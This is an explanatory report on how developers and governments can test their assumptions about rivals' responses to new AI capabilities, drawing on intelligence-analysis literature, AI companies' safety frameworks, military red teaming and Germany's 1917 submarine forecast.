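# Testing assumptions about how rivals will respond to a new AI capability before it is deployed

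## What these assumptions are and what it means to test them

Anyone who deploys a new AI capability assumes something about how others will respond. A company may expect competitors to copy the capability within months. A defence ministry may expect an adversary to hold back from an attack, or its allies to go along with the deployment. A response assumption is a claim about what another developer or state will do, and how soon, if someone deploys or withholds a given capability. Validating the assumption means checking it against evidence that could show it to be false. Deployment can mean public release, restricted access or military fielding, and a rival can be a competing developer or an adversary state. Allies respond too, but usually for other reasons, so they need separate treatment.

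A developer might train a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them. The developer could then release the model to the public, give access only to a chosen group (as some developers did with cyber-capable models in 2026), or keep it in house.

Each option depends on a guess about how close the competing developers are. If two of them will have the same capability in four months whatever happens, withholding it does little more than give defenders four months to repair software. If they are far behind, a public release shows them that the capability is possible, and perhaps how to build it. The developer must also guess whether competitors would respond to a restricted model by restricting their own or by releasing theirs to fill the gap in the market.

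An adversary state might try to steal the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. It might also hurry to use the security flaws it already knows about before defenders close them, spend more on its own programme, or become more cautious about attacking. Allied governments have banks and power grids to protect, and a developer that leaves them out of a restricted release is assuming that they will wait. A developer that keeps the model in house has to make as many of these guesses as one that releases it.

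### The kinds of response

| Response | What the other party does | With the cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Builds, buys or steals the same capability | A competitor trains a model with equal attack skills |
| Countering | Reduces what the capability can achieve, without matching it | A state takes its grid controls off public networks |
| Preventive action | Uses sabotage, cyberattack or force to stop a rival from gaining the capability | A state disrupts the developer's data centres before training ends |
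| Escalation | Raises the level of the conflict, by these or other means | A state answers with larger intrusions or a military threat |
| Bargaining | Offers or demands terms | A competitor proposes common rules for release |
| Changed alignment | Moves towards or away from a partner | An ally without access turns to another country's supplier |
| No change | Carries on as it would have done | A competitor ships its model on a date it had already set |

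A party can do several of these at once, such as bargaining in public while copying in secret. The last row is easy to forget, and forgetting it causes a lot of trouble later because a launch that a competitor had planned for a year looks much like copying to outsiders.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

"They will race anyway" is a common argument for deployment. The phrase has no named actor, act or date, so almost any later event will fit it. A testable version specifies the actor, the act, the time limit, the probability, and what the actor would do if the capability were withheld. With numbers invented for illustration:

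> If Developer A releases its model to the public on 1 March, there is an 80% probability that Developer B will, by 1 September, sell access to a model that solves at least as many tasks as A's on a named test of cyberattack skill. If A withholds its model and says nothing about it, the probability is 70%.

The word "anyway" implies that the two probabilities are close together, so someone who thinks that restraint spreads has to set them further apart. Game theory can be used to calculate how large a gap should change the decision. The time limit also commits the forecaster to an estimate of matching time, the time between one party's showing a capability and another party's reaching it.

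"The adversary will be deterred" needs the same treatment:

> If State A announces that its forces have fielded the model, there is a 95% probability that State X will not carry out a cyberattack that cuts power or water to civilians in A during the next twelve months. If A fields and announces nothing, the probability is 93%.

Written this way, the claim is much weaker. A quiet year would be little evidence for it, because a quiet year was very likely with or without deterrence. Deterrence accounts for only two percentage points of the 95% probability.

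Each element of the form guards against a known mistake. Time limits matter because general theories of politics often lack them. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, gives the example of the proposition that economic development and an influx of foreign ideas destabilise feudal societies, which implied that the Saudi monarchy would fall. The monarchy's survival since then does not refute the proposition, because it gave no date. Naming a specific actor, rather than "China" or "the labs", matters because, as the political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesised, people tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised and coordinated than it is (summarised in adambrown.info's *Jervis hypotheses on misperception*).

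The condition must also be precise. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) quotes a 1953 US intelligence paper on how the Soviet Union and China would react to military pressure for an armistice in Korea. The analysts judged that the Communist governments would probably agree if they faced a clear choice before any action began. They added that such a choice would be extremely hard to present beforehand, and that agreement would become much harder once action had started, because power and prestige would then be at stake. The forecast response therefore depended on the order of events as well as on the pressure. For the cyber model, "if A deploys" is too loose in the same way, because it covers both a release after a private warning to allies and a release that surprises them.

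Nobody can rewrite every assumption like this. Heuer advises analysts to find the "linchpin" assumptions, those whose failure would change the final judgment, and to try to disprove them rather than confirm them. He considers it a warning sign if an analyst cannot think of anything that would change his or her mind.

### Why testing is hard

Even a well-formed assumption cannot be fully tested, because only one course of events happens. If the developer withholds the model, nobody sees what competitors would have done after a release. Historians face the same problem even when they have all the documents. Jervis suspects that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known it would fight the whole Triple Entente, but he cannot say whether a different British policy might have appeased Germany earlier. He writes that such questions are hypothetical and permit no conclusive answer.

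Rivals also hide their plans. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) writes that accurate clues to another state's intentions are surrounded by noise and deception, so people can study the same evidence at length and still disagree. Better access to a rival's communications does not fully solve this. In his later article, Jervis recalls a historian's remark that the British cabinet, which greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions in the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, would have felt reassured if it could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But a government that knows its telegrams are being read can use them to deceive, and they then lose their value as evidence. A rival may not even know what it will do. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nations have sometimes bluffed, and sometimes made sincere threats but changed their minds when the moment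 came.

A test can also reveal a capability that the developer wants to keep secret. People who know a rival well can judge how it would react only if they are told what the capability is, so a developer that asks twenty outside specialists to play its competitors has to tell all of them about the model. A vaguer description reveals less, but then the specialists are reacting to something other than the real model.

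A rival can change its behavior in response to what it learns about a forecast. Suppose Developer A makes it known that it will withhold its model for as long as it believes Developer B is more than six months behind. B then has a reason to look slow. In deterrence, changing the rival's behavior is the purpose. Schelling stresses that deterrence means influencing an enemy's intentions as well as estimating them. A government that announces a capability to deter a rival is therefore changing the intentions it wants to measure.

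Finally, an act that looks like a response may have other causes. The United States and Japan answered each other's moves with growing hostility through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis thinks the exchange mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to accepting that dominance. Similarly, a competitor that launches a model two months after one's own launch may not be reacting to it. Two months is a short time to train a model from scratch, so the competitor probably started before it saw the first launch.

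Predictions stated as probabilities are harder still to score. As Jervis points out, someone who gives an event a 90% chance has not been proved wrong when it fails to happen once, and political situations seldom repeat. A single outcome still provides some evidence, though well short of proof. Suppose one analyst gives a 90% chance that B will match A within six months, another gives 30%, and B does not match. The first analyst gave this outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 70%, so anyone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by seven to one.

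When there are many cases, a better test is predictive accuracy, the share of a method's forecasts that match what the other party did. But there are few responses to new AI capabilities to study, and no two are alike. In practice, much of the available validation tests a method on other conflicts and assumes it will be as accurate in the case at hand. That assumption is only as reliable as the cases are similar.

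### Plausible accounts and predictive ones

When testing is impractical, people rely on their sense of how things usually work. According to CIA's *Combating Mindset*, analysts then base their forecasts on that sense. The result is typically a coherent story. Heuer calls this method "situational logic". The analyst starts from the known facts, considers what the other side wants and how it believes it can get it, and reasons forward to an outcome.

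The weakness of such stories is that they are easy to invent. Heuer recommends an exercise in which analysts suppose that an event they did not expect has already occurred and work backwards to explain it. They often find that they can build a quite plausible path to something they had thought unlikely. The exercise is a good way to loosen a fixed opinion, but it also shows that analysts cannot use plausibility to determine which outcome will happen. An account is predictive only when it rules something out in advance, and analysts can trust it more when, over many cases, the things it ruled out did not happen.

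Forecasts in the late 1970s that the Shah of Iran would survive show how plausible reasoning can mislead. Heuer reconstructs two propositions behind them: an authoritarian ruler under threat will defend his position with force, and popular agitation cannot overthrow such a ruler while effective security forces fully support him. Few people would dispute either proposition, and Heuer thinks both still look valid in retrospect. Many specialists held to them for several months after strong contrary evidence had built up. In the foreword to Heuer's book, former CIA deputy director Douglas MacEachin recalls many similar forecasts that were logically valid and almost unanimous but failed because one premise was itself an untested conclusion.

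A correct forecast doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis argues in his 1968 article that both men fitted each new Nazi action into what they already believed. If so, Churchill's success is little evidence that his reasoning would work on the next adversary.

### Mirror-imaging

Plausible stories about the other side very often come from mirror-imaging, which Heuer describes as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own side would in its place. In 1977, US intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss it because they saw no enemy against whom South Africa could usefully employ a nuclear weapon. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed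 the failure to predict India's nuclear tests, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". Heuer concedes that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing else to go on, but says the analyst should never put much confidence in the result.

A closely related error is a theme of Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that others know it too. During the Korean War, as US troops moved towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening in self-defence, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still certain that they had given it no cause for alarm. Rather than question their assumption, they concluded that the only explanation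 was China's unremitting hostility.

Assumptions about a rival's response can also be wrong when the two sides disagree about what counts as a harm. *Deterrence and Perception* points out that one party's punishment can be another's reward. A developer that blocks a country's access to its model may expect this to hurt the country, while that country's own AI firms welcome a home market without foreign competition.

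### The spiral and deterrence models

Jervis's 1976 book also describes two general ways that a show of strength or restraint goes wrong. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, which recommends conciliation, a state punishes or threatens another to improve its behaviour. The other state, angered or frightened, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first state decides that it was too mild and adds more punishment, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, which recommends firmness, a state makes concessions to improve the other's behaviour. The other state takes them for weakness, demands more, ignores later warnings, and goes too far.

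In the testable form above, the two models predict opposite effects. Where the spiral model applies, State X is more likely to commit some hostile act within a year if A fields the cyber model than if A withholds it, and where the deterrence model applies, State X is less likely to do so.

Which one applies depends largely on the other state. The handout lists the relevant questions, which are whether the state is an aggressor and sees itself as one, whether its claims are legitimate and it believes they are, how strong it is, and whether a concession would add to its power to take more. Jervis therefore treats the long argument between the two camps as more about the intentions of particular states than about theory. In 1968 he complained that writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral assumed the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo and gave little or no evidence for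 it. Much later, in *Psychology and Security*, he wrote that he believed greater conciliation might have produced a détente, but only a temporary one. He offered this as a belief because greater conciliation was never tried.

Spirals can also occur without a mistake. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) traces the rational basis of the spiral model to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes spirals in which a state knowingly threatens others to make itself safer. Reassurance about motives would do little in these cases, because the rival has understood the threat correctly. Both models come from the study of states and apply only loosely to companies, because a competing developer fears losing customers and staff more than it fears an attack.

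Since intentions often stay uncertain, Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong. They should be firm enough not to embolden an aggressor and conciliatory enough not to frighten a state that only wants safety. He adds that neither decision-makers nor academics have fully worked out how to do this. Restricted access to the cyber model still depends on the assumption that an adversary will see it as a defensive measure and not as a private stock of weapons, although it may look like the kind of policy Jervis recommends because it gives the tool to some defenders without giving it to everyone.

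## What developers and governments do before deployment

The largest AI developers have written some of their assumptions about each other into safety frameworks, the public documents in which a company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the protections it will apply to models that have them. Clauses in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks make part of each company's conduct depend on what competitors have built and how well they protect it. These clauses do not require the company to forecast how a competitor would react to its next launch.

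### Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It gave up that approach in a full rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while others trained and deployed models without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

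This argument for dropping the old commitment assumes that competitors would continue at roughly the same speed whether or not Anthropic paused. If a pause by a leading company made even one competitor slow down, the old commitment would have provided some safety. Anthropic does not estimate how much a pause would slow competitors. It concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

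Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were less strict than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who pushed for the revision inside Anthropic, reports that they let the company revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones.

In place of the old approach, Anthropic has three commitments that depend on competitors.

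| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
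| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

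The first commitment depends on a forecast of how soon competitors will have a similar model, although Anthropic doesn't define "soon". The duty to delay applies only when there is clear evidence that they won't have one soon. If Anthropic puts the chance that no competitor will have such a model within six months at 60%, it thinks it is probably well ahead, but it has no duty to delay because the evidence isn't clear. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It can still choose to pause at any time, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April revision after readers found the wording unclear.

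GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports that Anthropic justified the rewrite partly on the grounds that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. Such a declaration would have brought very costly protections or even a pause. The first commitment in the table creates a similar incentive, because a company must accept delay if it finds that it is clearly ahead, but not if it finds the picture unclear.

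A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress runs, or looks set to run, at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, "effective" scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

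Anthropic apparently crossed this threshold in November 2026. Early that month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company told investors that it might soon get there but had not found that any current model had. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice its development speeding up. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that by 10 November the wording in the share-offering document had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met". Techkoll, a Swedish site, is a weak source because its article is AI-written and takes the change of wording from a research-administration body called CASRAI. If the report is right, Anthropic now has to decide whether it has clear evidence of a lead, and it will find a competitor's acceleration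 even harder to date than its own.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing its models and explaining whether their benefits justify the risks. The report must discuss competitors only if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic must then set out what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, normally approve the report. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

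This required analysis comes closer than anything else in the three companies' frameworks to a compulsory review of assumptions about competitors, but it leaves out how they would react. If Anthropic had a model slightly better than anyone else's, a comparison with existing models would suggest that releasing it adds little risk. The release would add much more risk if it led two competitors to shorten their own safety testing, but the required analysis does not cover that possibility.

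Outsiders can check some of this reasoning. If the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions, Anthropic must send every section, apart from legally necessary redactions, to at least one external reviewer. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, so none has to see the whole report. The Trust can also ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the report may reach them up to a week after it reaches the board, so the board can decide before they have finished. Anthropic says it will try to reverse that order. The reviewers also see only what Anthropic knows about its competitors, which may be little. In a separate yearly check, a third party reviews procedure but not substance.

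Anthropic can also change the policy at any time with its board's approval. For that reason, thezvi's critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the policy is a plan of action based on trust, rather than a set of commitments.

Anthropic's chief executive holds a second, opposing assumption about competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that adopts responsible practices puts pressure on others to follow. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is a founder's recollection that names no company, practice or date, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Anyone could test the claim with fairly little effort by listing Anthropic's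 practices and recording when, if ever, each competitor adopted them.

The two assumptions are compatible if competitors would copy practices that require little sacrifice and attract staff, but not a pause. Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This relies on a third assumption, that those states would continue if others stopped.

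Anthropic has not always acted on its assumptions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's share-offering document as saying that it will slow down only if the whole industry does (apart from letting in outside evaluators), and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Yet on 30 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. This small unilateral pause is a chance to see whether competitors change course when one company slows down. But it is hard to learn much from it without knowing what the competitors had already planned, and the same difficulty arises with their replies to Amodei's September call to slow down.

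### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a short list of capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Internal advisers make recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

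Doubt therefore has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI needs evidence about a competitor before it can relax its safeguards, while Anthropic needs evidence about competitors before it must hold back. If OpenAI is only 60% sure that a competitor has released a dangerous model without safeguards, its own stay in place. OpenAI's test is also easier to apply because it concerns a model that has already been released, and anyone with access to that model can try to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's first test requires a forecast of competitors' private work.

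The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It could lead to a downward spiral in which each company's weaker safeguards justify the next company's. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this risk only slightly. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release would permit all of them to lower their safeguards to just above the careless company's level. Before using the clause, OpenAI has no duty to examine any assumption about whether other companies would respond this way. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would learn of it and could look at the evidence OpenAI chose to share.

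Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) states that some protections do society little good unless all relevant developers apply them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. For example, if three companies have equally dangerous models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will target that company. But the framework does not say how Google DeepMind would find out what other developers were doing, or how many would have to fall short before it changed its own plans, so outsiders have nothing definite to check.

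All three clauses concern other developers. OpenAI has published a study about how states might react, but it is far from a release procedure. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures about how AI could change relations between countries. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict this. The study lists technical questions that developers could help answer, such as how much computing power a country needs to reach an important AI capability and how the cost of training will change. The answers are relevant to how fast others can catch up, to racing, and to whether a state might strike first.

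Pruet and colleagues give the example of undersea sensing. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in that field tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary progress, and submarines that navies are ordering now might no longer be able to hide. A nuclear state that relies on hidden submarines would have to respond, perhaps well before 2040 if it believed the forecast. It would be pointless to guess its response without knowing whether the tenfold speed-up is realistic, and developers are better placed than governments to find out. However, Pruet and colleagues only pose the questions, and OpenAI does not tie any release decision to the answers.

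### Company managers in general

It would be unusual for companies to do much more than this. Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2005), in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, asked managers what they had considered when making competitive decisions. The managers had thought about competitors' past and present behaviour, but had seldom tried to work out how a competitor would react to the decision itself. Experienced managers who looked at the results thought the main reason was that such forecasts seemed to bring little benefit, because information about competitors was hard to get and their behaviour was hard to predict.

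The managers surveyed did not work for AI developers, so the survey's rates do not carry over to AI companies. In some ways, AI companies can predict competitors' reactions more easily. They have only a few serious competitors, whose models anyone can test on the day of release, and staff move between them. Reactions also matter more when a competitor can match a product within months. But the most important information, what a competitor is training now and when it will finish, is as secret as anything in ordinary business. The safety frameworks do show the pattern the survey found. The companies compare themselves with competitors as they are now and do not consider what competitors would do next. They may consider this in private, and a similar survey of AI companies would show whether they do.

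### Arms Control Impact Statements

The United States once had a law that came closer to requiring such an examination. Under a 1975 amendment to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, government agencies requesting money for a nuclear weapons programme, or for certain other large or sensitive military programmes, had to send Congress a statement analysing the programme's effect on arms control policy and negotiations. This was narrower than a forecast of how the Soviet Union would respond, but it was hard to do properly without one, because a new missile affects negotiations largely through what the other side builds or demands in response.

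The statements, known as Arms Control Impact Statements, were well timed because they reached Congress before it had approved the money. The first ones arrived in 1976, and the committees that received them complained that they were too brief and uninformative to be useful. Later statements were longer, but an administration that had already decided to ask for a weapon was still responsible for explaining what harm it might do. Administrations had little reason to write that a programme would provoke a Soviet response, and Congress could not easily prove that it would. The statements ended in the 1990s. Intelligence agencies made more direct forecasts of Soviet reactions, such as those to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

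A law of this kind would also be harder to apply to AI. The 1975 amendment worked through the budget, because the government paid for every weapon it covered. Private companies pay for most advanced AI models, so Congress has no comparable vote on them at which to demand a statement.

### Red teams and net assessment

The American armed forces have relied on red teams to find weak assumptions in their own plans, though the term now usually means people who attack a computer network or an AI model to find its weaknesses. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes how the military practice grew after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose planners had overrated the Iraqi security forces and failed to see that purging members of the ruling Baath party could feed an insurgency. The Army opened a school for red teams in 2004, and within a decade many of the regional and functional commands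 that run American operations had adopted similar methods. The school closed in 2021 without a successor. Many commands kept "red cells", which imitate the enemy, but gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning.

Gerber served on the red team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. It was clearly right about Assad, who stayed in power until December 2024. The Afghan challenge is harder to judge because the government fell in 2021, almost seven years after the mission ended, and the assumption, as Gerber reports it, had no time limit.

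A former member of the team chose these two examples, and she doesn't say how often the team's doubts proved unfounded. Neither assumption was about how a rival would respond to a new capability. The planners' response to the warnings is more instructive than how often the team was right. They accepted that the red team might be right but did little about it. They had no process for writing a contingency plan without an order, and they weren't required to show decision-makers the alternatives.

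Gerber borrows from a 2015 directive on intelligence analysis, which she says requires analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set those aside. She wants commanders to receive red-team findings routinely, and planners to record why they reject any of them. All planners would learn to test assumptions, perhaps in a two-hour module at first, and senior staff would get more training. Only commands with continuous, high-stakes planning would need a permanent team. Each review of a plan would include an audit of its main assumptions, and planners could use forecasts updated between reviews to see when an assumption was starting to look doubtful.

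The last proposal would suit AI well, because an assumption about a rival's progress can go out of date between two planning meetings. It is still only a proposal. Gerber also argues that wargames don't reliably test the assumptions behind a plan, since a plan can do well against an opponent's moves while resting on a false assumption that the game's designers shared. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, finds that the Pentagon has no department-wide framework for designing wargames or turning their lessons into policy, and that its central database is full of half-documented exercises. ARI wants Congress to fund a crisis simulation centre that would set standards and measure results.

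Net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of two sides over years or decades. Because it includes how each side is likely to adapt to the other, it is the part of defence planning closest to forecasting a rival's response. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment did this work from 1973, mostly in classified studies. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the administration's priorities. The office advised the secretary and never had the power to delay a weapon until someone had studied how rivals would react.

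### Approval rules for military AI

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior Pentagon officials review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the weapon enters service. The military must test that such a weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The approval process therefore covers how a rival might counter the weapon, but the directive does not call for a similar test of whether a rival would copy it, attack the programme or escalate a crisis because of it.

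Outside advice tends to have the same gap. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter recommends that the Pentagon have its own experts vet vendors' claims, introduce AI in phases so that it can keep assessing the results, and train senior officials to judge the technology realistically. These recommendations all concern whether the technology works. Panter also assumes that too much scepticism would give less scrupulous competitors the advantage, but presents this as a reason to adopt AI rather than as something to test. A phased introduction could also test this assumption if officials wrote down beforehand what they expected a rival to do after each phase.

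### Britain, NATO and China

The British Ministry of Defence and NATO each have a handbook on how to question assumptions. The ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* was last revised in 2021, and NATO's handbook covers what it calls alternative analysis. In 2022 the ministry also set up its own office for net assessment and challenge. Staff could apply the techniques in both handbooks to an assumption about a rival's use of AI, but neither handbook requires them to do so before a new system enters service. One can infer little from the handbooks' existence about how often commanders ask for such work or change a decision because of it.

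The public record on China is thinner. The People's Liberation Army trains against a dedicated "blue force" that plays the enemy, most famously at the Zhurihe base in Inner Mongolia. The blue force is closer to an American red cell than to a team that questions its own side's plans. Before fielding a new AI system, Chinese planners may well study how the United States would react, but outsiders have little evidence either way. It would be mirror-imaging for an American official to assume that they do because a careful American planner would.

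## Past forecasts of rivals' reactions and what happened

Governments have sometimes written down how they expected a rival to respond and then acted on the forecast, and historians can compare these records with what happened. Germany made such forecasts before its submarine campaign of 1917, Britain before it first dropped foil strips to jam German radar in 1943, and the United States during its missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

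### Germany's submarine campaign, 1917

By the end of 1916 neither side could break through on the Western Front, and a British blockade was cutting Germany's food supply. German submarines were already attacking merchant ships, but with restrictions meant largely to avoid war with the United States. On 22 December, Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the German Admiralty Staff, urged Field Marshal Hindenburg to back an unrestricted campaign, in which submarines would sink any ship heading for Britain, even a neutral one. He wrote that Britain would then have to ask for peace within five months.

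His argument was mostly arithmetic. Britain depended on imported food, so he estimated how much shipping carried its supplies and how much of that shipping Germany could take away.

| Step | Million gross tons |
|---|---|
| British merchant fleet | 20 |
| Less ships on military work (8.6), in coastal trade (0.5), under repair (1) and serving Britain's allies (2) | About 8 left |
| British ships that docked in Britain, from port statistics for summer 1916 | 6.75 |
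| Plus ships of other Allied countries (0.9) and neutral ships (3) | 10.75 in all (the parts add up to 10.65) |
| Ships sunk in five months, at 0.6 a month | 3 |
| Two-fifths of the neutral ships, whose owners would be too frightened to sail | 1.2 |
| Total loss | 4.2, or 39% of 10.75 |

With the restrictions in place, he expected submarines to sink 400,000 tons a month, or 2 million tons (about 18%) over five months, a loss he thought Britain could withstand. By his estimates, lifting the restrictions would remove an extra 2.2 million tons. More than half of this (1.2 million) depended on how neutral shipowners would respond rather than on sinkings.

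According to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Holtzendorff recruited economists, grain merchants, a newspaper editor and experts from banks, heavy industry and farming to produce the figures. They took their statistics from British newspapers, trade journals and Lloyd's Register of ships. The team knew a great deal about British tonnage and prices but much less about what the British government would do when food ran short.

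Holtzendorff was sure that Britain could not ration food as Germany had done, because the British government lacked the authority and the people lacked the discipline. This was roughly the reverse of mirror-imaging. He also dismissed convoys, in which warships escort groups of merchant ships. He thought that bad weather, inexperienced captains and crowded ports would make them impractical, and that a group of ships would be an easy target.

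He accepted that the United States might well enter the war, but argued that its entry would come too late to matter. American troops would need ships to cross the Atlantic, and American money was no substitute for them. Most of the German vessels interned in American ports would be useless to the Allies because Germany had arranged to sabotage them. He expected that the United States would not fight on alone once Britain had made peace.

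All of this was reasonable if the war was going to end by August 1917. Holtzendorff called success an absolute certainty, so he had no reason to ask what American entry would mean in 1918, and the memorandum has no plan for a longer war. Someone who gave the five-month forecast a 70% chance would have had to plan for the other 30%, in which Germany would face a fresh enemy with a large population and plenty of time.

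The Kaiser, the chancellor and the military commanders approved Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign on 9 January 1917. It began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

The forecast of sinkings was accurate, but Britain did not ask for peace. According to Herwig, submarines sank an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 tons a month for the next two. That makes about 3.03 million tons in five months, against a forecast of 3 million. American troops also arrived as slowly as Holtzendorff had expected, with only 225,000 in France by the end of 1917.

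The British government took control of most imports, mixed other flours into bread, and gave grain priority over other cargo. The country needed 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry. Officials forced farmers to plough up about a million acres of grassland in 1917 and another million in 1918. By changing what it produced and consumed, Britain eventually freed 6.7 million tons of shipping, more than the total loss Holtzendorff had forecast. Convoys started in earnest in the summer of 1917, and of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in them, only 393 were sunk. Germany also had to let the main European neutrals keep trading with Britain, which removed much of the fear that his figure of 1.2 million tons depended on.

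American entry mattered most after Holtzendorff's deadline. By the summer of 1918, 10,000 American soldiers were reaching France each day. The US Navy escorted 962,000 of them, and almost half of those sailed in eighteen of the interned German ships that had been expected to be useless.

Holtzendorff mistook a forecast of tonnage for a forecast of Britain's behaviour. He subtracted losses from a fixed quantity of shipping, although the British could move ships from other work, grow more food and change what they ate. Herwig also blames a shortage of submarines, since only about 32 were on patrol at a time. More submarines might have won the war, but the shortage cannot explain why the forecast failed, because Germany's submarines sank as much as the forecast required.

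The memorandum's forecast looked reasonable in the spring of 1917. That April, Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the British navy, told a visiting American admiral that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop the losses, and that he saw no way to do so. Jellicoe also underestimated Britain's ability to adapt, so knowing his views would have made the Germans more confident in the forecast.

Some Germans saw the danger, including Karl Helfferich, who ran the treasury. In a secret memorandum of February 1916, he warned that the navy had not proved its assumption and that the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. The Spectator (1917) relayed this from a newspaper correspondent who had seen the document. But by the time of the final decision, Helfferich and other critics were mostly disputing the navy's statistics. Herwig thinks that by agreeing to debate tonnage, they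 let the navy rule out every other option.

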